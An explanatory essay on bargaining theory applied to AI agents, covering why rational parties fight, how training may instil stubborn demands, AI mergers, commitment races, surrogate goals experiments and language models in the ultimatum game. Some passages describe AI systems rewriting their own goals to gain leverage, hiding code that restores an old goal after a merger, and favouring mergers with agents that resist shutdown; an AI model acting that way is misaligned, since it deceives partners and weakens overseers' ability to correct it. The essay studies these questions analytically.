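# Would imperfectly trained AI agents bargain worse than ideal rational agents?

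## What an ideal bargainer does, and how training could produce something else

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement, but who want different agreements, try to settle on one. Economists and political scientists have developed a theory of bargaining since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with traders, firms, unions and states in mind. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied it to AI systems. Among other things, they worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, and about what would happen if several such systems with different goals competed for the same resources.

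Fighting wastes things that both sides want, so in theory competent agents should usually find a deal. It is less clear that this holds for agents produced by gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce a measured error or raise a measured reward. Such an agent bargains in whatever way its training instilled. To judge how much it loses as a result, we first need to know what a perfectly rational agent would achieve in the same position, and even that agent would not achieve everything.

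### Dividing 100

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want a resource worth 100, such as a block of computing capacity. They can agree on a split or fight. Each has a 50% chance of winning the whole resource, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each of them. These two payoffs of 40 are the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they reach no agreement. Each side's reservation price, the worst terms it could accept without being worse off than with no deal, is therefore a share worth 40. Any split that gives each side at least 40 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. The surplus, the total gain from agreeing instead of fighting, is 100 − 80 = 20, which is the sum of the 10 that each side would lose by fighting.

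An outcome is efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Every split of the full 100 is efficient, even 90 for A and 10 for B, which B would never accept. A fight in this example is inefficient because, before anyone knows who will win, both sides would prefer 50 each. It is therefore a bargaining failure, an outcome (deadlock, delay or conflict) that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have made.

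The numbers are adapted from an example by the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) also gives the general version. If A wins with probability p, and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to a fight. A change in A's strength moves this range but doesn't change its width. If A has a 70% chance of winning, the range runs from 60 to 80, which is still 20 wide, so a stronger party has reason to ask for more but no extra reason to fight. The result holds if there is a true probability of winning that both sides could in principle agree on, neither side likes gambling, and they can divide the prize finely. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the same model for a conflict between AI systems and people. With even odds and a fifth of the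 resources destroyed, war is worth 0.4 of the pot to each side, the same as in the example here.

None of this determines a particular split. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed one for heavily idealised bargainers, who are "highly rational", equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. He required that the solution leave no joint gain unused, treat the parties alike when their positions are alike, and stay the same when options other than the chosen one are removed. The only rule that meets these conditions selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains, (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), where u is what a party gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one. In the example, the product is (x − 40)(60 − x), which is largest when A's share x is 50. If A has a 70% chance of winning, A's share rises to 70.

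In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill values what he receives much more than Jack does. This kind of surplus comes from wanting different things, so AI systems with different goals might gain a lot from trading.

Nash's solution leaves out the haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, put it back. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a cake of size 1, and every rejection costs time. Each player has a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received a round later. A rational proposer offers the other player exactly what that player could get by refusing and waiting, so the first offer succeeds, and the first proposer's share is

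(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

The players agree without delay, and their patience determines their shares. If both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer gets about 53%, and this share approaches one half as both players become more patient. If the proposer's factor is 0.95 and the other player's is 0.9, the proposer gets 69%. If the factors are swapped, the proposer gets 34%.

There is a complication in the proof that matters for agents that learn by experience. As Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, points out, Rubinstein's answer is not the only stable one under a weaker test. If one asks only that neither player could gain by switching strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed, then any division at all can be stable, because each player can simply refuse anything below a set amount. The stricter test, subgame perfection, asks whether the refusal would still make sense if a slightly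 lower offer actually arrived. It would not, and the other solutions disappear. But when both players follow such strategies, the lower offer never arrives. A learning agent in that position would have no experience to tell it that its refusal was a mistake. (With three or more sufficiently patient players the unique prediction fails even under the stricter test, and some of the stable outcomes are wasteful.)

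### Why rational parties still fight

If a better deal always exists, something must stop rational parties from reaching it. Fearon found two convincing explanations. One is that a party has private information (facts about its strength, costs or wishes that the other party cannot see) and an incentive to misrepresent it.

Suppose instead that B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30. Only B knows which, and A puts a 60% chance on 30. A makes a single final demand. If A leaves B 40, B accepts whatever its cost is, and A keeps 60. If A leaves B only 20, B accepts if its cost is 30, and A keeps 80; otherwise they fight, and A can expect 40. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 to A on average, which is more than 60. So if A is perfectly rational, it makes the larger demand and accepts a 40% risk of a fight that costs both of them.

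B could announce that its cost is 10, but a B with a cost of 30 would make the same claim, so A learns nothing from it. Fearon proves that when announcements have no downside for the sender, the risk of war is the same as with no communication at all. Signals can carry information if sending them is burdensome enough that a weak party would not do it, but for states these tend to be actions such as mobilising an army, which themselves raise the risk of war. His historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 100%, which bargaining theorists call mutual optimism. Japan could not easily correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would not have believed a bare assertion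 and a detailed one would have given away the plan.

The other cause is that the two sides can't make commitments, which are binding restrictions on one's own future choices that others can believe. Even if both sides know everything, there may be no deal that would hold. If whichever side attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth 55 to either side. Peace would then have to give each of them at least 55 out of 100, which no split can do. Some splits are still better for both sides than a fight, but at least one side would be tempted to break any of them.

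Shifts in power have a similar effect. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 90%, B's prospects in a later fight will be worth nothing, and A will be able to demand the whole resource. A might promise not to, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it has the power. B may therefore attack now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Goldstein expects this problem to be severe between people and AI systems, whose capabilities can grow quickly and in jumps. It would presumably also arise between two AI systems that improve at different speeds.

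Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adds miscoordination to the list. Two agents who are unsure about each other may each commit to a narrow set of acceptable settlements, and the sets may not overlap, even though each commitment was the best choice given what the agent knew. Clifton also gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems could escape the older problems by letting rivals inspect copies of them or by building a joint successor to carry out a treaty. One is that systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign or inspect one another. Another is that stronger powers of commitment do nothing by themselves to prevent incompatible commitments. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, similarly argue that general progress in AI may not remove bargaining failures caused by private information, because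 these come from the parties' incentives and not from a lack of ability.

### How much ideal traders lose

Economists can calculate the unavoidable loss in one simple kind of bargaining. A seller owns an object that a buyer might want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range of possible values for the other. Either can walk away, and no outsider adds money. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that if the two ranges overlap and every value in them is possible, no set of bargaining rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

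Without an outside subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail, because both sides have a reason to misstate what the object is worth to them. A buyer who values it at 0.9 would like to pass for one who values it at 0.6, and the seller would like to overstate its value. Rules that make honesty worthwhile must let each side profit from telling the truth, and if every worthwhile sale went ahead, those profits would add up to more than the trade produces. When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy would have to average 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade.

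The best possible rules in this uniform case allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. An ordinary procedure achieves this. Both players name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Rational players shade their prices, so a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58, a buyer with a value of 0.7 bids 0.55, and they don't trade although both could have gained. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, calculates that perfect efficiency would yield average gains of 1/6, while the best rules yield 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gains.

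Ideal bargainers complete only about 56% of the sales that would benefit both sides, and an observer who knew both sides' values would see them walk away from the rest. The loss in total gains is much smaller because the missed sales are the ones with the least to gain.

The figure of 27/32 is for the uniform case. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any two independent distributions of values, the best rules capture at least half of the possible gains, and that one half is the limit for some distributions. Schottmüller calculates that if the traders knew their own values only coarsely, in about four grades, the achievable share in the uniform case would rise to 97.5%, because they would have less private information to hide. According to Clifton, agents who could verifiably reveal private facts, on condition that the other side commits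 to a particular agreement, would always have an efficient outcome open to them.

So a trained agent should be compared to what rational agents could achieve with the same information and the same means of proof. Two language models that capture 80% of the gains in the uniform game fall 20 points short of the full gains, but only about 4 points short of the most that any agents could capture when values are private. If the models can see each other's values, the theorem doesn't apply, and the whole 20-point loss needs some other explanation.

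### What training selects for

A language model gets its bargaining behaviour in two main stages. In the first, developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human writing, using gradient descent to adjust its parameters toward better predictions. The model learns to imitate that writing, which includes examples of people haggling, with their opening moves, ideas of a fair price and mistakes. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make the kinds of response that scored well more likely.

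Neither training stage includes a check for rationality. An assistant has usually gone through a second stage that favours helpful and agreeable answers. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way represent their users poorly. They disclose the user's private information without being asked and give up contested positions after little resistance.

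The same researchers then trained a small, four-billion-parameter model directly on six bargaining and scheduling tasks. When the model played the buyer, it opened below its target price 78% of the time, compared with 3% before training. A combined version averaged 0.627 across the tasks, about level with the much larger GPT-4.1 at 0.625 and GPT-5.1 at 0.619. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also reports that this kind of training mattered far more than model size. How a model bargains therefore seems to depend heavily on what its trainers scored, and not only on its general ability. But scoring higher for one's own side is not the same as bargaining ideally, because two agents that both push harder may reach fewer deals.

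Which strategies work in training also depends on the agent's partners. In the earlier example of a resource worth 100, suppose A is trained against partners who accept anything above 40. Always demanding 59 succeeds every time and earns more than the Nash split of 50, so reinforcement learning will favour it. If B is trained the same way with its own yielding partners, the two agents' demands add up to 118 when they meet. They fight, and each can expect 40, although either could have had 41 by giving way. This problem would not have shown up in training, where both agents scored very well. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) mentions the related difficulty that the opponent is a changing part of the environment, so what the model learned against earlier opponents may not fit later ones.

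Training can remove some of these habits. If some of A's partners had also insisted on 59, the resulting fights would have lowered A's score, and the updates would have discouraged the rigid demand. A capable model may also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and reason its way to a concession it never practised. The habits most likely to survive are those whose harmful effects never lowered the score.

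This suggests four possible flaws. An agent may be a stubborn bargainer, keeping to a fixed demand even when conceding would serve it better. Two agents may follow different fairness norms (rules for choosing among the divisions that would benefit everyone) and so insist on incompatible divisions. An agent may have wrong beliefs about its rival, such as how strong the rival is or how soon it will back down. And training may have rewarded aggression, so that an agent threatens or attacks when it could settle.

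### Errors, and preferences that make conflict attractive

An agent would want to be rid of some of these flaws but not others. Suppose an agent believes it has a 70% chance of winning when the true figure is 50%. It values a fight at 60, turns down an offer of 50, and ends up with an expected 40. It has lost 10 by its own standards, so it has reason to welcome better information. An agent with a mistaken strategy would also want to correct it, because it wants to do well and has picked a poor way to do so. Fearon separates such cases from his two rational causes. He calls it bounded rationality when leaders with the same information reach different conclusions because the world is too complicated for them.

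Clifton describes a different possibility, conflict-prone preferences, in which an agent's values make fighting less bad for it. The extreme forms are pure spite, where an agent acts as though its aim were to minimise another's success, and unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks these extremes are unlikely. Milder versions narrow the range of acceptable deals. If A and B each counted a unit gained by the other as half a unit lost to themselves, each would need about 47 of the 100 instead of 40, and the range would shrink by two thirds. A small misjudgement or a little private information could then prevent a deal.

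Such preferences could come from training that scores agents against one another, or from copying human biases that people themselves would not endorse. If the preferences are strong enough to leave no agreement that both parties prefer to fighting, a fight between them is not a bargaining failure in the sense used here, however bad it is for everyone else.

This affects what to expect from more capable systems. An agent that gets better at reasoning has an incentive to find and fix its errors, but no similar incentive to remove a desire to see its rival lose, because the edited agent would pursue the wrong things by the agent's current values.

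Stubbornness and fairness norms are harder to classify. If B knows that A will never take less than 55, and B is willing to yield, A gets 5 more than an even split by being rigid and may want to stay that way. But if B also insists on at least 55, the same rigidity is a mistake. An agent might refuse a 45–55 split because it treats a fairness norm as a useful convention or because it cares about fairness in itself, and the refusal would look the same either way. An experimenter can separate some of these cases by changing what the agent knows. If the agent accepts the split after learning the true odds, a false belief was the obstacle. If it still refuses, the cause is its strategy or what it wants.

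## The argument that capable AIs would merge or settle instead of fighting

A fight between two AI systems destroys things they both want, and a capable system would know this. It would presumably look for a way around the obstacles that Fearon and Clifton list, and it might have options that people and states lack. The most ambitious suggestion is that rival AIs would merge.

### Merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *trade or merge?* (2008), compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company depends on managers and staff who have aims of their own. Two AI systems could avoid this last problem by building a third AI whose goal combines theirs, checking during construction that it has this goal,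 and handing over everything they own to it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing system runs, and that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Suppose each system has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how much the system wants it. The new AI would then maximise

w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B,

where w is the weight on A's goals. Clifton uses the term "value handshake" for building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

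Merging helps A and B keep an agreement, but they still have to agree on w. In the earlier example of a resource worth 100, if each system's utility is simply its share, the merged AI gives everything to the side with the larger weight, so A gets all 100 at w = 0.51. With equal weights, every split is equally good, and they would need a tie-breaking rule or a lottery. The results are less extreme if each extra unit matters less than the one before. When utility is the square root of the share, equal weights lead to an even split and w = 0.6 gives A about 69. In both cases, the two systems can disagree about w as much as they disagreed about the split.

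### Enforcing a deal

Dai returned to the idea in 2019, mainly to consider what merging would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, but AIs that can merge don't need laws for that. Merging could also put AIs with some safety measures at a disadvantage, since an AI that lets people shut it down or change it can't easily merge with one that doesn't.

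Dai also argued that people fail to cooperate mainly because they can't enforce deals, rather than because they can't agree on terms. For example, everyone in a large company might gain if shirking and infighting stopped, but nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. A critic answered that children fight over toys, couples argue about the dishes, and countries go to war because they can't agree on terms. The critic suggested that even war requires some disagreement about who would win, because if both sides knew the odds, they could avoid the losses of fighting.

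Dai replied with an example. Suppose everyone knows that country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with B submitting on nine of the ten numbers. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway, with the same 90% chance of winning. B's total chance of defeat is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so agreeing to the roll cuts its chance of survival from 10% to 1%. B also avoids most of the expected cost of war, but it does better to fight at once if it values its independence at more than $10 trillion. B could surrender in return for a payment that makes up for the lost 10%, but once in control, A could take the payment back.

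This is Fearon's commitment problem, and merging would help most here. If A and B hand everything to a successor that honours the result of the roll, neither has an army left to attack with.

### Objections to easy coordination

Merging is harder to imagine for systems without an explicit utility function. If a trained network has anything like one, it may be spread across the same parameters as everything else the network does. Dai replied that the AIs would only need to isolate the parts that encode their goals, and could then train a successor on a weighted average of the outputs. If some networks can't be separated this way, others nearly as intelligent might be, and these would outcompete the rest because they could merge.

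That reply concerns which systems would win in the long run. It gives less reason to expect merging among the first capable systems, which will have whatever structure gradient descent produced. Reading a rival's goals from its parameters is likely to be difficult, and the developers of today's networks can't do it reliably.

Other critics thought that AIs might find coordination harder than people do. People have bodies, so it is hard for them to hide from punishment, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere might easily break an agreement and disappear. AIs could also differ from one another in their goals and ways of thinking much more than people do, which would make them less predictable to each other. Dai answered that AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution could, and that some of these minds will be much better at coordinating than people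 are. Because coordinating well is a large competitive advantage, Dai argued, designers or competition will select for it.

But selection doesn't always favour cooperators. In biology, an animal that benefits from cooperation without contributing can do better than those that contribute, and its genes spread. Dai agreed that unconditional cooperation would not last, and had in mind cooperation with some mechanism to ensure that it is mutual. If such a mechanism works, it prevents freeloaders from gaining this advantage, but AIs might not have one in time.

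### What disclosure and commitment can fix

Some causes of conflict look like problems that technology could solve. Suppose A's chance of winning depends on a secret weapon. Proving the odds to B would help them settle, but A would have to describe the weapon, which would let B prepare for it. Clifton suggests that A and B could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies report back only what is necessary for a deal. Alternatively, A could reveal everything once B commits not to use the information against it, and they could then settle by a lottery with the same odds as the war.

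Agents will sometimes reveal how strong they are simply because they can prove it. The strongest have a reason to prove their strength, because weaker rivals will then give way. Rivals can then infer that any agent that stays silent is weaker, so the next strongest have a reason to prove their strength too, and so on down the line. This reasoning fails if an agent can't prove its strength without also exposing a weakness.

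AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they have these tools for inspecting or redesigning one another. Until then, they would be hardly better than people at making credible agreements. Even a system that could build a more transparent successor would need time to do so, and a rival that skipped this step might pull ahead. Clifton thinks this competitive pressure is most plausible early on, when several AI systems are gaining power at once. Flaws left over from training would also have had the least time to disappear at that stage.

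Partial progress in making commitments credible could even increase the total losses from conflict, because agents may commit to threats more often. According to Clifton, this happened in some internal models of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

### Incompatible commitments

Stronger commitments don't help two agents that commit to incompatible demands. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that their demands clash.

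Taking this risk can be rational. In the example of the resource worth 100, a fight is worth 40 to each side. Suppose B can either lock in a demand for 59 or stay flexible. If A and B are both flexible, they split evenly, and if only A has locked in 59, B accepts 41. Let q be the probability, in B's view, that A is flexible. Locking in is worth 59q + 40(1 − q) to B, and staying flexible is worth 50q + 41(1 − q). So B should lock in its demand if it thinks q is more than 10%. If A reasons the same way, both lock in and fight, and each can expect 40.

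The result depends on how much each side would lose by fighting. If the loss were 30 instead of 10, B would have to be more than 70% sure that A was flexible before locking in the same demand. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more agents would accept fair ones, and thinks that overall, smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But an agent with unusual values or beliefs about its rivals could still decide that an extreme demand was worth the risk.

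B could look at A's commitment before choosing its own, but DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* why B might refuse to. Suppose the agents bargain through programs that can respond to each other. A can include a clause that raises its demand if B looked first, assuming that an agent that looks before deciding is probably willing to adapt. If B expects such a clause, it may prefer to commit without looking. B could also write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but A has an incentive to demand more from such programs.

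If all capable agents reasoned about bargaining in the same way, each could make a fair demand and count on the others to do the same. DiGiovanni doubts that they will. The best way to bargain depends on the other party, so agents with different histories may settle on different methods. They also may not be able to predict each other from past behaviour, because most of it will come from encounters with lower stakes. Separately trained networks fit this description well. In the earlier example, two agents each had good evidence for demanding 59, but that evidence came from training against partners who yielded, not against each other.

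### Would an agent correct its own flaws?

An agent has reason to correct its errors but not to give up its values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) adopts AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument for self-correction, but adds an exception for when others know that an agent is rational and treat it worse because of that. An agent also has to discover its error before the error leads to a fight.

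An AI that wants paperclips will judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, so it will normally keep its goal. DiGiovanni notes that views about decision theory, meaning what makes a choice rational, aren't self-correcting either. An agent has to use its current standard to decide whether another would be better.

An agent may also make itself more stubborn on purpose. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one rewrites its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, and the other can see this, the other will probably accept $20. Insisting on $80 without changing its goals wouldn't have the same effect, because the other agent could treat it as a bluff. Judged by its original goals, the first agent is better off for having changed them. But if both agents do this, both get nothing.

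Suppose agents meet at random, two flexible agents split evenly, and a share s of the population has become stubborn in this way. A stubborn agent gets 80(1 − s) dollars on average, and a flexible one gets 50(1 − s) + 20s. Stubborn agents do better as long as they make up less than 60% of the population, so stubbornness would spread until it reached that share. At 60%, more than a third of meetings end with both agents getting nothing, and everyone averages $32 instead of the $50 they would get if all were flexible. None of them is making a mistake that reflection would reveal. Miller and colleagues describe a similar mixture of aggressive and passive agents, and Clifton cites a bargaining model by the economists Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi in which some stubborn agents survive because being more rational carries a penalty.

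An AI's ability to rewrite its goals also makes a merger harder to trust. A paperclip maximiser might agree to give thumbtacks half the weight in its goals, but hide a program that later restores its old goal. Its partner has to guard against this, and so does the modified AI, because it now cares about thumbtacks and doesn't want to change back.

Even an honest merger can go badly for one of the AIs involved. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both adopt a half-and-half goal. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared standard this is a good deal, since the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip maximiser approved each change at the time, but it ends up working against the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected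 itself with a rule against any later change that its original goal would oppose, but that rule would have given its partner less reason to trust it.

### Making failure cheaper

If capable AIs do clash, they could still reduce the damage. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents don't need to agree on a fair division to do this.

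In one version, simulated conflict, A and B bargain as before but agree that if they fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the example of the resource worth 100, the simulation gives each side a 50% chance of the whole resource without the losses of a real war, so failed bargaining leaves each side with 50 on average instead of 40.

An agent with less to fear from failure may demand more, in which case its rival would be better off refusing the arrangement. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent's demand is the same whether or not its rival joins. Under foreknowledge independence, the demand is also what it would have been if the agent had known from the start that its rival wouldn't join. For example, an agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60% whether or not its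 rival joins, but would have demanded 50% if it had known from the start that its rival wouldn't. Researchers don't yet know whether the second condition is necessary.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them a year later. Suppose Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless the agent withdraws from a market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses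 nothing.

For this to work, Alice has to believe that the agent really cares. She also has to choose the harmless threat, but she has no reason to prefer it if the agent responds to both threats equally. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, or slightly more concerned about the burning.

DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. AIs might make hasty commitments that rule out these improvements, or insist on different versions and so recreate the bargaining problem. Developers could also prevent their use by accident. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was available to approve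 it.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can respond to threats in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

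Without detailed instructions, some models seemed inclined never to give in to a threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers suspect that training text is responsible, because people who make an odd threat in writing usually have some reason to think it will work. Before the main experiment, the researchers had to write detailed instructions about which threats to take seriously in order to get a usable baseline.

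They then compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the 101 scenarios, mostly using responses to ordinary threats as the model answers for the matching surrogate threats, and tested it on the other 32.
- **Three steps:** one request asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, another had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and a third asked for a decision on the rewritten text. The last request didn't mention surrogate goals.
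- **Three steps with a trained translator:** this was the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The main score measured how closely a model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat matched its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. The researchers sampled each scenario 20 times, squared the difference between the two probabilities, and averaged over scenarios. With so few samples, even identical probabilities would tend to look different, so they subtracted the error they expected from chance. A true average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points.

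Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. The order was the same across the language models, although GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting requests that its three-step results covered only 55 scenarios. Fine-tuning also worked better on the model's own earlier responses than on the more capable GPT-4's. Both fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

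A surrogate goal shouldn't affect anything else the agent does. To check this, Oesterheld and colleagues used 1,216 situations in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Under the three-step method, the models' choices shifted by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. With prompting, the shift was a little over 5% when the models reasoned in writing before answering and more than 10% when they didn't. Fine-tuning produced a shift of about 9%. Prompting also lowered some scores on general ability tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. The researchers favour the three-step method overall.

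The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well follow a plain instruction more reliably. The design was also limited, since the agent could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. No second agent took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. The researchers chose the goal themselves and didn't test whether a model would think of adopting one. DiGiovanni reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

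## Language models in the ultimatum game

In Oesterheld and colleagues' experiment, an agent could only give in to a threat or refuse. In the ultimatum game, a player called the responder has the same kind of choice about an offer. The other player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything, and there is no second round. Economists have run the game with human players since the early 1980s, so language models' results can be compared with many human ones.

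The disagreement point is zero for both players, so the surplus is the whole sum. A responder who cares only about money should accept anything above zero, and a proposer who knows this should offer as little as possible. Like Rubinstein's result, this textbook prediction relies on subgame perfection. Under the weaker test of Nash equilibrium, any split can be stable.

### How people play

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports that human proposers offer around 40% on average and that responders often refuse offers below 20%. The most common offer is an even split. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) estimates that about half of responders refuse offers below 20%.

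A generous offer can therefore be selfish. Suppose half of all responders refuse 20 out of 100 and nobody refuses 50. Offering 20 then earns the proposer 0.5 × 80 = 40 on average, while offering 50 earns 50. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, people give only about 28%, so part of what they offer in the ultimatum game is probably there to avoid a refusal.

Polachek and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in Northeast India in which the stakes ranged from less than two hours' wages to about 1,600 hours' wages. At higher stakes, proposers offered smaller shares of the sum and responders were less likely to refuse low offers.

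### Six models in both roles

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six language models in the ultimatum game, with hypothetical sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers repeated every combination 50 times and asked the models to give a reason for each answer. As responders, the models named the smallest share they would accept.

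| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes of behaviour in language models. In "Spock mode", a model maximises its payoff, so it offers very little and accepts almost anything. In "human mode", it offers close to half and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", which they hadn't expected, it gives away considerably more than half.

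The same model can make very different offers in different situations. Llama 3.3 offered another AI more than 90% of the money when it played for itself, but only around 20% when it advised a person. DeepSeek, playing for itself, offered another AI about 54% of $10, and the offer fell by 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the stakes, to roughly 6% of $10,000. When the responder was a person, DeepSeek offered about half at every stake. For four of the six models, the stakes and the types of player together explain at least 84% of the variation in offers. Their behaviour is therefore regular, but it depends on details that don't affect the textbook prediction.

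Araujo and Uhlig measured how much the proposers gave up by comparing each result with the best one available. They assumed that a person accepts 25% or more and refuses anything less, and that an AI responder has the same average minimum as the model making the offer. With $10 and a human responder, a proposer can get at most $7.50. A proposer who offers $5 gives up a third of that, and one who offers $2 gives up all of it because the person refuses.

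When the models played for themselves against another AI, the loss ranged from 8% for GPT-5 mini to 96% for Llama 3.3. Against a person, GPT-5 mini's loss rose from 8% to 60%, and Mistral's rose from 11% to 65%.

These figures combine two kinds of loss. Llama 3.3 gave away nearly everything, but the outcome was efficient because the responder received it. GPT-5 mini usually offered people too little, and under the 25% rule both sides then got nothing, which is a bargaining failure. The size of this second loss depends heavily on the assumed cut-off. When GPT-5 mini advised a person against an AI, it conceded almost nothing to the other side and still lost 96%, which can only happen if most of its offers fell just short of its own minimum of about 1%.

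### What the models said about their offers

Models mostly justified very generous offers as a way to avoid refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to be more certain of getting something. Many models mentioned fairness, but often as a way to get the offer accepted, and they kept using the word when higher stakes led them away from an even split. GPT-5 mini reasoned that a rational responder should accept any positive amount, and offered 1%.

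Models made some errors in game theory. They called the game zero-sum, although a refusal hurts both players, or recommended "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games. Araujo and Uhlig also treat calling an altruistic split a Nash equilibrium as an error, but such a split can be one if the responder would refuse anything less.

In the first version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig suggested that training models to be helpful assistants may have made them too polite. In the abstract of the revised version, they instead attribute the generous offers to the risk of refusal. The models' stated reasons are weak evidence for this, as Araujo and Uhlig warn. A better test is to remove the responder's power to refuse.

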